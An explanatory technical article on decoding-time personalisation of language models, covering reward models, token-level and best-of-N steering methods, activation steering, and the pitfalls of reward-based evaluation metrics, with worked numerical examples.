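# How to tell whether decoding-time personalisation of language models follows user preferences

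## What does it mean to personalise a language model while it generates text?

Decoding-time personalisation adapts a language model's output to one user, either while the model generates text or by choosing among several texts it has generated. Everyone shares the same unchanged model, and only the procedure that turns its predictions into words differs from person to person. For example, if two people ask how to learn Spanish, the one who enjoys points, badges and daily streaks should get a study plan that includes them, and the one who can't stand them should get an ordinary plan.

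Researchers often evaluate these methods with a reward model, a second model that scores responses higher when people prefer them. A method can score well even when its text ignores the user. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing how these methods work, starting with how a language model generates text.

### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Thanks for your" it might give "help" 0.5, "email" 0.3 and "patience" 0.1, with the remaining 0.1 spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a paper on copyright and generative AI, distinguishes the model, which outputs this probability distribution, from the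 separate sampling procedure that selects a token. That procedure is called decoding. The selected token is added to the text and the model computes a new distribution for the next position, repeating the process until a special token ends the response.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Multiplying hundreds of small numbers is awkward, so researchers add their logarithms instead. The log-probability of "help" is about −0.69 and that of "patience" about −2.30, and values closer to zero mean likelier tokens. Many steering methods add a score to each token's log-probability, based on how well the token suits the user. Long responses have large negative totals just because they contain more tokens, so researchers often divide the total by the number of tokens before they compare two responses.

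*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the common decoding rules. Greedy search always takes the most likely token, here "help", and can miss a better sentence that begins with a less likely word. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and draws one at random. With k = 2, it draws "help" 62.5% of the time and "email" 37.5%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold p, so the set is larger when the probability is spread over more tokens. Temperature sharpens or flattens the whole distribution before the draw.

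None of these rules depends on who is reading, but they show where one could intervene. Control at this stage needs no retraining, as Wang and colleagues stress, and the same technique works with most current language models. The unmodified model is called the base model.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

To steer towards what a user likes, a method needs a way to measure it. Developers usually train a reward model on many preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. In the standard design, described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small layer added to an ordinary language model converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single number, the reward r.

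The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that long predates language models, connects these numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person picks A and 0.27 that they pick B. If the person picked A, the training loss for this pair is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If they picked B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

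The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. A reward of 2.0 therefore means something only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several weaknesses of the formula. The formula doesn't allow ties, reduces all of a response's qualities to one number, and assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which people don't reliably do. Reward models trained this way also tend to score longer responses higher.

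### What a shared reward model does with disagreement

A global reward model learns from all users' pairs together, treating the users as interchangeable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that conflicting preferences then count as noisy readings of one common truth. Suppose sixty of a hundred users always want bullet points and forty always want prose. The best-fitting reward for bullet points exceeds that for prose by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The difference would be the same if all hundred users each chose bullet points six times in ten. The global model ranks bullet points first in both cases, but in the first case that ranking is always wrong for the forty users who want prose.

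With more than two candidate responses, training on pooled preferences can rank highest a response that is nobody's first choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled data ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another candidate. The measure is named after an old voting rule. Suppose users rank four styles of feedback on a draft. Sixty per cent rank them blunt, mild, rambling, gushing, and the other forty per cent rank them gushing, mild, rambling, blunt. Blunt feedback beats each alternative 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.60. Mild feedback beats blunt 40% of the time, gushing 60% and rambling always, so its count is 0.67 and it ranks first. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score. Real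 reward models meet neither condition, so the pattern should hold only approximately.

Developers sometimes want a bland compromise, but it does harm when a minority needs something the majority doesn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off customers. These customers would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The students who depend on the grant lose much more than the majority gains. A milder example is the wordiness of chatbots, which Lambert attributes partly to training on the average taste of many labellers. Labellers tend to like long answers, which an individual user may not want.

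A personalised reward model takes the user as an additional input. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu et al., 2025) writes it as a function r(x, y, u) of prompt x, response y and user u. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan et al., 2025) describes a common design with a large shared part, which captures how preferences vary in general, and a small set of numbers specific to each user. Only the small set needs fitting for a new user, using the few preference pairs that person has supplied.

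Xie and colleagues note that one person's interactions with a system are often too sparse to learn much from. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) compared a global reward model with models trained separately for each user, measuring quality by similarity to the user's own text. On paper titles, the per-user scores tracked quality better, with a mean correlation of 0.37 against 0.24 for the global model. On product reviews, however, the per-user model gave nearly the same score to every candidate for a quarter of the users, while the global model did this for none. Pooling data across users therefore makes the scores more stable but loses the individual differences that personalisation is meant to capture.

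### Why not retrain the model for each user?

The direct alternative is to give each user their own language model. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2024) considered this in *LaMP*, which introduced one of the standard benchmarks for personalised text. They rejected it because training takes heavy computation, especially for large models, and a service with millions or billions of users would have to store all the models and keep them ready to run. Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) give the same reasons in *LongLaMP* and add a privacy risk. An attacker can sometimes work out whether a particular document was in a model's training data, which matters much more when the documents are someone's emails.

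Developers can personalise a model without retraining all of it by training a small add-on for each user, called an adapter. Researchers do this routinely. Zhang and He, for example, trained adapters as a baseline for the twenty or thirty users with the longest histories in each task, and the method is practical at that scale. For a large service, Rezk and colleagues still judge per-user training by reinforcement learning (repeatedly adjusting the model towards higher reward) infeasible, because someone must manage all the adapters, the training is unstable, and it takes orders of magnitude more computation than steering the model during generation. Their argument depends on scale, so it is weaker for a company with fifty clients.

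### Three records of what a user wants

Every method has to infer a user's preferences from data the user has produced. Researchers mostly use the user's choices, writing, or direct statements of what they want, and each is only a partial record of those preferences.

PRISM is the best-known collection of choices and ratings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to include some that touched on their values or on controversies. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation. The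 ratings show that people do disagree. Among US participants, even the model chosen most often had at most a 45% chance of coming first when it appeared beside three random others.

A rating shows which of the four available replies someone liked best and roughly by how much, but not why, or what they would have liked better. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so PRISM has little evidence about people's taste in longer text. It also has little data per person. In the version that Rezk and colleagues used, the people they tested adaptation on had each supplied an average of 14.5 preference pairs.

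The second kind of record is the user's own writing. LaMP has seven tasks, of which three are classification tasks, such as predicting which of two papers a researcher will cite. In the other four, the model writes short texts, namely news headlines, paper titles, email subject lines and rewritten tweets. Each user has a profile of past inputs and outputs, such as the abstracts and titles of a researcher's earlier papers, and the model must write the next title as that researcher would. LongLaMP covers longer texts, including emails, paper abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. The model's output is compared with a reference text, which is what the user actually wrote for the same prompt.

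The profile shows in detail how somebody writes, but it is less clearly evidence of what they want to read, since a researcher who writes dense abstracts may well want plain explanations from an assistant. It also contains no rejected alternatives, so it doesn't directly show what the user would have disliked. In LongLaMP's review task, the prompt already includes the product description, the user's star rating and a summary of their experience, which leaves largely the wording and the choice of detail to personalise. Most of LaMP's data is also public, and Salemi and colleagues warn that models may have seen some of it in training, which is why they drew the email task from a restricted collection.

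Finally, a user can state a preference directly, such as "I dislike gamified learning." Nobody has to infer it from behaviour, and anyone can check whether a study plan awards badges. But the statement doesn't specify what the user would like instead, how strongly they feel, or what the dislike covers, such as whether a weekly quiz counts as a game. People's general statements may also poorly match their reactions to actual text. Before the conversations in PRISM, participants rated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them in an AI model. Afterwards, they rated how well their favourite model had done on the same qualities and how much each had mattered to their choice. The later ratings correlated only weakly with the earlier ones. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the task, the models or the conversations may explain some of the gap, so the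 weak correlation may not mean that people don't know what they want.

### From preference data to the user's verdict

Four measures are commonly used to judge the text that a steered model generates. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the generated text shares with the reference text. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the user wrote "cheap flights to Rome" and the model wrote "flights to Rome cheap", ROUGE-1 counts four matching words and ROUGE-L counts three. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings in context, so "inexpensive" can match "cheap". An LLM judge is a language model that receives instructions, the prompt and one or more responses, and returns a rating or picks the better response.

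These measures all apply to finished text, which arrives late in a longer sequence:

preference data → reward model → steered scoring → generated text → the user's verdict

A reward model learns from data about the user's preferences. During generation, a steering method combines the reward with the base model's log-probabilities and uses the combined score to choose among tokens or candidate responses. The user may or may not like the resulting text. Some methods don't need a reward model. For example, in-context learning puts examples of the user's choices or writing directly in the prompt.

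Rezk and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a personalised reward model should also evaluate the text it helps generate, because a metric can test one step of this process without testing the next. A reward model may rank nearly all of a user's past response pairs correctly but have too little weight in the combined score to change the output. The combined score may favour the right response when comparing two finished ones, even if the base model would never generate anything like it. Generated text can also share most of its words with the user's past writing without being what they want now.

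## How do the steering methods change what the model writes?

A steering method can act on the prompt, the model's internal computations, the next-token probabilities, or the choice among finished responses. Most of the methods below act on the probabilities, and most of those add some form of weighted reward to the base model's log-probability. They differ mainly in where the reward comes from and what the user has to supply.

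### Adding a reward to each token's score

Reward-guided decoding in its simplest form comes from Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*. At each position, the procedure takes the k tokens that the base model rates likeliest. It appends each one in turn to the text so far, and a reward model scores the result. Each candidate token v then gets a combined score:

score(v) = log p(v) + λ · r(text so far + v)

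The procedure adds the highest-scoring token to the text and moves to the next position. The weight λ sets how much the reward counts, and at λ = 0 the base model writes as usual. In practice, ARGS adds the reward to the logits, the model's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities (*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, 2026). Using logits instead of log-probabilities doesn't change the ranking, because the two differ by the same amount for every token at a given position.

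Suppose the user who can't stand gamified learning asks for a Spanish study plan, and the model has written "Reward yourself each week with a". The base model gives "badge" a probability of 0.6 and "film" 0.3. A reward model that reflects this user's taste scores "badge" 0.1 and "film" 0.9.

| λ | Score of "badge" | Score of "film" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.51 | −1.20 | badge |
| 0.5 | −0.46 | −0.75 | badge |
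| 1 | −0.41 | −0.30 | film |

The base model's log-probability is ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, higher for "badge" than for "film", while the reward is 0.8 higher for "film". The choice changes from "badge" to "film" when λ times 0.8 exceeds 0.69, which happens at a λ of about 0.87. Below that value, the model still writes "badge" even though the reward model ranks the two tokens correctly.

ARGS can also draw a token at random in proportion to e^score. With λ = 1 and only these two candidates, it picks "film" about 53% of the time, so even a weight that flips the greedy choice leaves "badge" nearly as likely as before the flip. ARGS considers only k candidates, so if "film" isn't among them, it can't pick "film" at any value of λ. Khanov and colleagues used k = 10 and λ = 1.5 for their main model and found little difference between 10 and 40 candidates. Very large weights made the text less coherent.

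ARGS uses the same reward model for every user. This model is trained on crowd workers' judgements of which responses were more helpful and harmless. Personalising ARGS means replacing that reward with one that depends on the user.

### Rewards for unfinished text

The combined score has a mathematical justification, but only for complete responses. Suppose the goal is to maximise the average reward minus β times the steered distribution's divergence from the base model's. The best distribution then gives each response y a probability proportional to p(y) · e^(r(y)/β). The logarithm of this expression is the combined score, with λ = 1/β.

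Choosing one token at a time requires a reward for unfinished text. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) point out in *GenARM* that ARGS gets this reward from a model trained only on complete responses, so its scores for fragments are unreliable. For example, "Reward yourself each week with a badge" might continue "if you like that sort of thing, or skip it if you don't", which could change how well the advice fits a user's preferences. Another option is to complete the response for every candidate token and score the results, but with 10 candidates for each of 128 tokens, one reply would require up to 1,280 completions.

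GenARM instead trains an autoregressive reward model, which scores every next token directly. The reward model is itself a language model, with its own next-token probabilities q, and the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under q. Xu and colleagues train it on ordinary preference pairs with the same kind of Bradley–Terry loss, so that preferred responses end up with higher totals. During generation the score becomes:

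score(v) = log p(v) + λ · log q(v)

If q gives "badge" 0.2 and "film" 0.6, then at λ = 1 the products of the two models' probabilities are 0.12 and 0.18, so "film" is the more likely of the two.

Xu and colleagues proved that restricting rewards to log-probabilities doesn't limit what the reward model can represent. Any set of rewards for the responses to one prompt becomes a set of log-probabilities after subtracting the same constant from each. This doesn't affect Bradley–Terry training, which uses only the differences between rewards. The proof covers only what the model can represent, and training on a finite set of pairs may not find the right log-probabilities.

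To serve different users, GenARM trains one reward model per quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and adds up their log-probabilities using weights that the user sets. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that separately trained reward models can conflict when combined, and that all of them have to run at every token. PARM instead trains a single reward model that takes the user's weights as an input. A small layer turns these weights into a small matrix inside an adapter on the reward model, which changes how the reward model scores tokens. The base model does not change.

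Both methods personalise only within the qualities that the developers chose in advance. No mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness expresses a dislike of badges. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, loosen this by taking the preference as text. Their reward model computes a list of features for each candidate token and a list of weights from the description of the preference, and the token's reward is the weighted sum:

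score(v) = log p(v) + λ · w(preference) · log(q_trained(v) / q_original(v))

The features are log-ratios that compare the reward model after preference training with the same model before it. A token that training made twice as likely has a log-ratio of about 0.69. The features don't depend on the user, so a new preference changes only the weights. Chen and colleagues also proved a bound on the error for a preference absent from training. The bound grows with the distance between that preference's weights and the nearest ones already learned, so it guarantees little for a preference unlike any in the training data. The training preferences were synthetic descriptions attached to prompts, so PAD learns how text should reflect a described preference without learning from any one person's choices.

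### Amplifying the difference that the user's information makes

A language model can also supply the reward itself. Contrast methods compare two sets of predictions, one that reflects the user's information and one that doesn't, and exaggerate the difference. The simplest version, which Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, call an influence vector, runs the same model with and without the user's history:

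score(v) = log p_with(v) + λ · [log p_with(v) − log p_without(v)]

Suppose that adding "I dislike gamified learning" to the prompt lowers the probability of "badge" from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises that of "film" from 0.3 to 0.4. The preference has changed the probabilities, but "badge" is still more likely. The bracket is −0.18 for "badge" and +0.29 for "film", so any λ above about 0.47 puts "film" first.

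This method needs no training or preference pairs. It works only if the added information shifts the base model's probabilities in the right direction, because the formula amplifies that shift. The formula also amplifies every other effect of the added text. For instance, a prompt that mentions badges in order to reject them may still make the word "badge" more likely, and increasingly so as the effect is amplified.

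Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, repeat the amplification several times for each token. The user writes a short preference prompt, and the model predicts the next token with it (p₁) and without it (p_base). Each round t computes u_t = α(log p_t − log p_base), the scaled difference between the current distribution and the unprompted one, and then updates:

log p_(t+1) = [η · (u₁ + … + u_t) + tλη · log p₁ + log p_t] / (tλη + 1) + constant

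The first term pushes the result further towards the preference. Of the other two, one keeps it near the original prompted prediction, with a strength set here by λ, and the other keeps it near the previous round. For t = 1, the formula reduces to the simple amplification above with a weight of αη/(1 + λη). Later rounds push the already shifted distribution further. The rounds are arithmetic on probabilities the model has already produced, so the model runs only twice per token.

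In both of these versions, the user's information has to reach the model, which is a problem if the model runs on someone else's server. *CoSteer* (2026) uses a small model on the user's device to predict the next token with and without the private context, while a large cloud model receives only the question. The cloud model sends its logits to the device, which adds the difference between the small model's two predictions, picks the token with an update much like Amulet's, and sends back only that token. This requires the two models to share a vocabulary and the cloud service to release its logits. The private context never leaves the device, but the personalised text does, one token at a time, and it may reveal some of that context. The design allows for a filter on the device that removes personal details first.

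### Learning the difference from past choices and writing

People often can't describe their own taste well, so *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) infers it from preference pairs. The method starts with a list of attributes such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical". For each attribute, a small language model computes the log-probability of a response under two system prompts, for example "You are an AI assistant" and "You are an emotional AI assistant". The difference between the two log-probabilities measures how emotional the response is, and computing it requires no training.

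Drift then finds how much each attribute matters to the user. For every preference pair, it subtracts the rejected response's attribute scores from the preferred response's. It adds up these differences and scales the resulting list of weights to length one. If the totals are 3 for "concise" and −4 for "emotional", the weights are 0.6 and −0.8, and a negative weight steers away from the attribute. During generation, the large model's logits shift by the weighted differences:

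steered logits = large model's logits + λ · Σ weight_i · (small model's logits with attribute i − small model's logits without it)

For Drift, Kim and colleagues fitted weights for 41 attributes and used the seven with the largest absolute weights for generation. A developer can add an attribute by writing another prompt, which makes Drift more flexible than GenARM, whose qualities have to be trained, but the list must still include something close to what the user cares about. Drift is also designed for 50 to 100 preference pairs per user. Kim and colleagues report that PRISM users supplied 19.5 on average, and the six users they tested were among the few with more than 50.

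Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, use the user's own writing. Their method, CoPe, trains a small adapter for each user and contrasts the adapted model with the unadapted one:

score(v) = log p_user(v) − α · log p_base(v)

At α = 0 the text comes from the adapted model alone, and higher values favour tokens that are distinctive of this user. The ratio of a token's adapted-model probability to its base-model probability can be misleadingly high for rare tokens. A token with probability 0.0001 under the adapted model and 0.000001 under the base model has a ratio of 100 and could score higher than every sensible word. CoPe therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the adapted model is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token's probability is 0.5, CoPe excludes tokens with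 a probability below 0.05.

Training the adapter also requires examples of what the user wouldn't write, so Bu and colleagues generate three generic responses to each past prompt and use the one with the lowest user score as the rejected response in a preference pair. CoPe is only partly decoding-time personalisation because each user needs a trained adapter, though the shared model stays fixed.

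### Choosing among whole responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, use nearly the same contrast as the influence vector but apply it to text that the model has already written:

score(text) = (1 − λ) · log p(text given question) + λ · log p(text given question and preference)

At λ = 1 this is the ordinary log-probability with the preference in the prompt. Larger values of λ make the first weight negative, and at the paper's default of λ = 20 the weights are −19 and 20. A response then scores well if the stated preference makes it much more likely.

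Suppose a model writes two study plans with the preference in the prompt. The gamified plan has a log-probability of −40 without the preference and −42 with it. The other plan, built around a conversation partner, has a log-probability of −46 without the preference and −44 with it. At λ = 1, the gamified plan scores higher, at −42 against −44. The conversation-partner plan scores higher once λ exceeds 1.5, and at λ = 20 it scores −6 against −80.

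REAR doesn't use this score to alter each token's probability, partly because of how Zhang and colleagues derive it. They treat the model's log-probabilities as reflecting a hidden reward, with one part for answering the question and another for satisfying the preference. The reward for a single token also includes terms for the value of everything that could follow, which take a lot of computation to calculate. These terms cancel when the rewards are summed over a complete response, leaving only a constant that is the same for every candidate. The score omits them, so it is exact for ranking complete responses but not for choosing individual tokens.

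The other, practical reason is that altering each token produces a single output, whereas scoring finished text allows a choice among any number of candidates. Each candidate also comes from the ordinary prompted model, so a weight of 20 can lead to an odd choice of response but can't add odd words to it.

REAR also ranks segments, using a tree search. The model writes several continuations up to the next line break, the search uses the score to choose which to extend, and the process repeats. The search can therefore drop a gamified plan after its first paragraph. The theoretical argument is weaker for unfinished segments, because a value term for the rest of the response remains and may differ between candidates.

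Best-of-N generates N complete responses and returns the one with the highest score. REAR is one of many scores it could use. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, which uses a personalised score r(x, y, u). This score can come from a personalised reward model or an LLM judge that has information about the user in its prompt. Chen and colleagues tried best-of-N with PAD's reward model and ten candidates. Best-of-N matched some preferences better than token-by-token steering did, but its results varied more between runs.

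Best-of-N avoids the problem of scoring fragments, and it works with any model that returns text. But as Du and colleagues note, it can't return a response the model never wrote. If 5% of the model's responses would suit the user, sixteen independent candidates have a 56% chance of including at least one suitable response. If only 1% would, the chance is 15%, however good the scorer is.

### Adding a user direction to hidden states

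Between reading a token and predicting the next one, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called hidden states, which each of its layers updates in turn. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, a direction, to the hidden state at a chosen layer:

steered state = hidden state + α · direction

The later layers then continue from the altered state. The method relies on the hypothesis that some qualities of text, such as formality, correspond roughly to directions in this space. Du and colleagues caution that this approximation is for small changes and doesn't guarantee that a larger α produces more of the quality.

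One way to find a user's direction, which Zhao and colleagues call a style vector, uses the user's past texts. For each text, the model writes a generic answer to the same prompt. Subtracting the generic answer's hidden state from that of the user's text, and averaging the differences over all the texts, leaves roughly what is particular to the user.

Much of anyone's writing is boilerplate. SteerX tries to find the parts that reflect a user's preferences by computing how much likelier each token in a past text becomes when the model has also read the user's other texts. Tokens whose likelihood rises a lot are treated as driven by preference. A language model turns these tokens into a coherent description, which existing steering methods then use instead of the raw history. A token can also become likelier because the user keeps writing about the same subject, so the test can mistake a recurring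 topic for a preference.

A style vector also inherits the gap between how people write and what they want to read. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, look instead at what users ask the assistant to change. When someone replies "make it shorter" or "show the derivation", the model produces a revised answer. UPSHIFT subtracts the hidden state of the first answer from that of the revised one and averages these differences over the user's conversations:

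direction = average over conversations of (state of revised answer − state of first answer)

A single revision may just correct a fact or move to a new topic. Averaging relies on such changes varying from one conversation to the next while the user's lasting preferences recur. If hidden states had only two numbers and two conversations gave differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average would be (2, 0), which keeps the shared change and cancels the rest. With few conversations, or a user who always asks about the same thing, more of the unrelated changes would remain in the average.

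A single average also can't represent someone who wants brief answers about cooking and long ones about law. FleetPilot, the method in Du and colleagues' paper, builds a separate pair of directions from each past interaction. It runs the model on the user's past question and answer twice, once with relevant history from the same user in the prompt and once with history from other people. Only the history changes between runs, so it causes the difference in hidden states. FleetPilot records this difference at two points within a layer: after attention, where the model combines information from different tokens, and at the output of the feed-forward step that follows. For a new question, it retrieves the most similar past interactions, averages their directions at each point and adds the averages at the same two points.

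Du and colleagues acknowledge that the two contexts may also differ in topic, length or factual content, so the directions may not isolate preference. FleetPilot also leaves retrieved history in the prompt, so any benefit from steering is in addition to that of in-context learning.

### Putting preferences in the prompt

In-context learning, which puts the user's past choices or writing in the prompt, is the simplest method. It needs no special access to the model, and new information takes effect immediately. But long histories take up space, and irrelevant records can distract the model. In Du and colleagues' headline task, ten past examples worked no better than five. Because in-context learning requires so little, it is the natural baseline for the other methods here.

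Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, choose more carefully what goes into the prompt. EXACT has a list of attributes modelled on Drift's, and for each of the user's preference pairs it looks for the set A that maximises:

log p(preferred response given prompt and A) − log p(rejected response given prompt and A)

EXACT starts with no attributes and repeatedly adds whichever one raises this difference most, up to a fixed number. With 40 attributes and a limit of five, this takes at most 200 evaluations per pair, while testing every set of five would take 658,008. EXACT stores the chosen attributes with the original prompt. When a new question arrives, it finds the most similar stored prompt and adds a line such as "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic" to the question, and the model then writes normally.

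Storing attributes by prompt accommodates a person whose preferences vary from one prompt to another. Yu and colleagues describe a user who preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for last-minute study tips. Drift's single set of weights would average the two preferences. However, each stored set of attributes can rest on a single comparison, so one careless choice may shape the answers to every similar question. Anyone can at least read the attributes EXACT produces and see whether they fit the user.

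### Learning from new users

All of these methods need some information about the user, and a new user has supplied none. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects it during use. For each question, T-POP writes two responses. It builds the first with reward-guided decoding, using its current estimate of the user's taste. It builds the second with the same score plus an uncertainty bonus, which is larger for tokens that would make the pair more informative than earlier comparisons. The user picks a response, and T-POP retrains a small reward network on all choices so far with a Bradley–Terry loss. After a set number of rounds, T-POP stops collecting choices and writes only the first kind of response.

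Without the bonus, both responses would follow the current estimate and often be nearly identical, so the user's choice between them would reveal little. The drawback is that users see some responses written partly to learn about their preferences. In the experiments, GPT-4o played the user and chose according to an assigned preference such as "concise", so its choices were probably more consistent than a person's.

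λ also means something different in T-POP than in ARGS, because T-POP's formula, as Qu and colleagues write it, adds the reward to the token's probability instead of its logarithm. In the earlier example, the probability of "badge" is only 0.3 higher than that of "film", so the choice flips at λ = 0.375 instead of 0.87. Values of λ from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the formulas look alike.

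UserAlign takes the best-of-N approach. The user compares pairs of responses from a fixed pool that the model has already generated, and UserAlign uses these choices to find the response that suits them best. It treats the choices as consistent and free of error, which keeps the number of comparisons small but makes the method less reliable when a user hesitates or misclicks.

The table compares the families of methods. "Text only" means the method works with a service that returns only the finished response.

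| Family | Where it intervenes | Access to the model | What it uses as its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-guided decoding (ARGS, PAD, GenARM, PARM, T-POP) | Next-token scores | Next-token probabilities or logits | A separate reward model |
| Contrast methods (Amulet, CoSteer, Drift, CoPe) | Next-token scores | Next-token probabilities or logits; CoPe also trains an adapter | The difference between predictions with and without the user's information |
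| REAR | Choice among responses or segments | Log-probabilities of generated text | The same kind of difference, added up over the text |
| Best-of-N, including UserAlign | Choice among finished responses | Text only | A personalised reward model, an LLM judge or the user's own comparisons |
| Activation steering (style vectors with SteerX, UPSHIFT, FleetPilot) | Hidden states | The model's internals | None; a direction computed from past text or conversations |
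| Attribute selection (EXACT) | Prompt | Log-probabilities of past responses to select attributes; text only to generate | The gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses |
| In-context learning | Prompt | Text only | None |

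## What do reward-based metrics measure?

Papers on reward-based steering often measure success with one of four metrics. Reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy are measured on pairs of responses that the user has already compared. Mean reward and reward win rate are measured on new text that the steered model generates and the user usually hasn't seen.

### Ranking responses the user has already compared

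Reward-model accuracy uses preference pairs held out of training. For a prompt x and user u, call the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻:

reward-model accuracy = share of pairs with r(x, y⁺, u) > r(x, y⁻, u)

A reward model that ranks the preferred response first in eight pairs out of ten has an accuracy of 80%, while guessing gives about 50%. Accuracy tests the step from preference data to reward model. High accuracy means the reward model has learned something that separates the responses people chose from those they rejected.

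A reward-based metric may measure something other than the user's taste. Rezk and colleagues built a dataset of preferred and rejected paper titles, and at first they used a language model to write the rejected ones. Simple classifiers could then tell the two apart by signs of machine writing, without any information about the researcher's preferences. So they switched to rejected titles that people had written for similar papers.

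The result also depends on which pairs are in the test. On PRISM, the global reward model in the same study scored 77.9% on a sample with one pair per user, but 64.5% on all pairs from unseen users. It beat the personalised reward models both times, so the top rank was more stable than the score.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the difference. Rewards of 2.0 and 1.9 count as much as rewards of 2.0 and −5. During generation the size matters, because the reward competes with the base model's log-probability. Rezk and colleagues therefore introduced policy accuracy, which replaces the reward with the full score s used to steer:

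policy accuracy = share of pairs with s(x, y⁺, u) > s(x, y⁻, u)

For reward-guided decoding, the score of a response is a sum over its tokens:

s(x, y, u) = Σ [log p(token) + λ · r(token)]

Suppose the user who can't stand gamified learning compared two 40-token Spanish study plans and preferred the one built around a conversation partner to the one with badges. The table shows the totals of each plan's log-probabilities and rewards.

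| Plan | Base log-probability | Reward | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner (preferred) | −46 | 4 | −42 | −34 |
| Badges (rejected) | −40 | 1 | −39 | −37 |

The reward model ranks the pair correctly, which counts as a success for reward-model accuracy. At λ = 1 the pair counts as a failure for policy accuracy, because the base model scores the badge plan 6 higher and the reward model scores the other plan only 3 higher. The combined score ranks the pair correctly when λ is greater than 2.

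The two metrics can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a second user prefers the badge plan, but the reward model wrongly gives the same two rewards for this user. The pair counts as a failure in reward-model accuracy but, at λ = 1, as a success in policy accuracy, only because of the base model. Policy accuracy therefore means little without the base model's accuracy on the same pairs. Rezk and colleagues report that baseline. They also report policy accuracy with a global reward model, which shows whether personalising the reward improves policy accuracy.

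However, the base model's score is an average per token, while the guided score is a plain sum, which favours shorter responses unless the rewards offset this. Some of the gap between a guided model and its base model may therefore come from length.

Policy accuracy tests the step from the reward model to steered scoring. It also works for in-context learning, where each response's score is its average log-probability with the user's examples in the prompt. But Rezk and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show what the model will write.

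### Scoring the text that the model writes

Mean reward and reward win rate test the next step, from steered scoring to generated text. The steered model answers a set of prompts, and a reward model scores the answers:

mean reward = average over prompts of r(x, steered response, u)

Like single rewards, mean rewards have no fixed unit and are useful only for comparison. Averages across several reward models are even harder to interpret, because a point may be much easier to gain on one model's scale than on another's.

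Chen and colleagues report that PAD, which steers towards a preference described in text, raised the average score on one of their two test sets from 0.32 to 1.28. The score is averaged over three reward models, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, with PAD aiming at one quality at a time. Helpfulness rose by 0.25, harmlessness by 0.20 and humour by 2.43, so humour accounts for about 84% of the improvement. A user who wanted helpful answers would therefore learn little from the average.

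The reward win rate avoids the problem of units by counting only which response scores higher:

reward win rate = share of prompts with r(x, steered response, u) > r(x, unsteered response, u)

However, the win rate counts a tiny improvement as much as a large one. Suppose steering raises the reward by 5 on one prompt and lowers it by 0.2 on nine others. The mean reward rises by 0.32, but the win rate is only 10%. Weak steering also often leaves the response unchanged, which produces a tie. This formula counts ties as losses, so splitting them evenly would give a higher win rate for the same responses.

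Both metrics score the text with a reward model, so neither measures the user's own judgement of it. How well they indicate that judgement depends on which reward model is used.

### When the same model steers and scores

Evaluation is circular when the same reward model both steers the text and scores it. Suppose a useless reward model gives each response a random number unrelated to its content. Best-of-N generates 16 candidates, keeps the one with the highest number, and compares it with one ordinary response. All 17 responses are equally likely to have the highest number, so the selected response wins 16 times out of 17. That is a reward win rate of 94%, even though the selected responses fit the user's preferences no better than ordinary ones.

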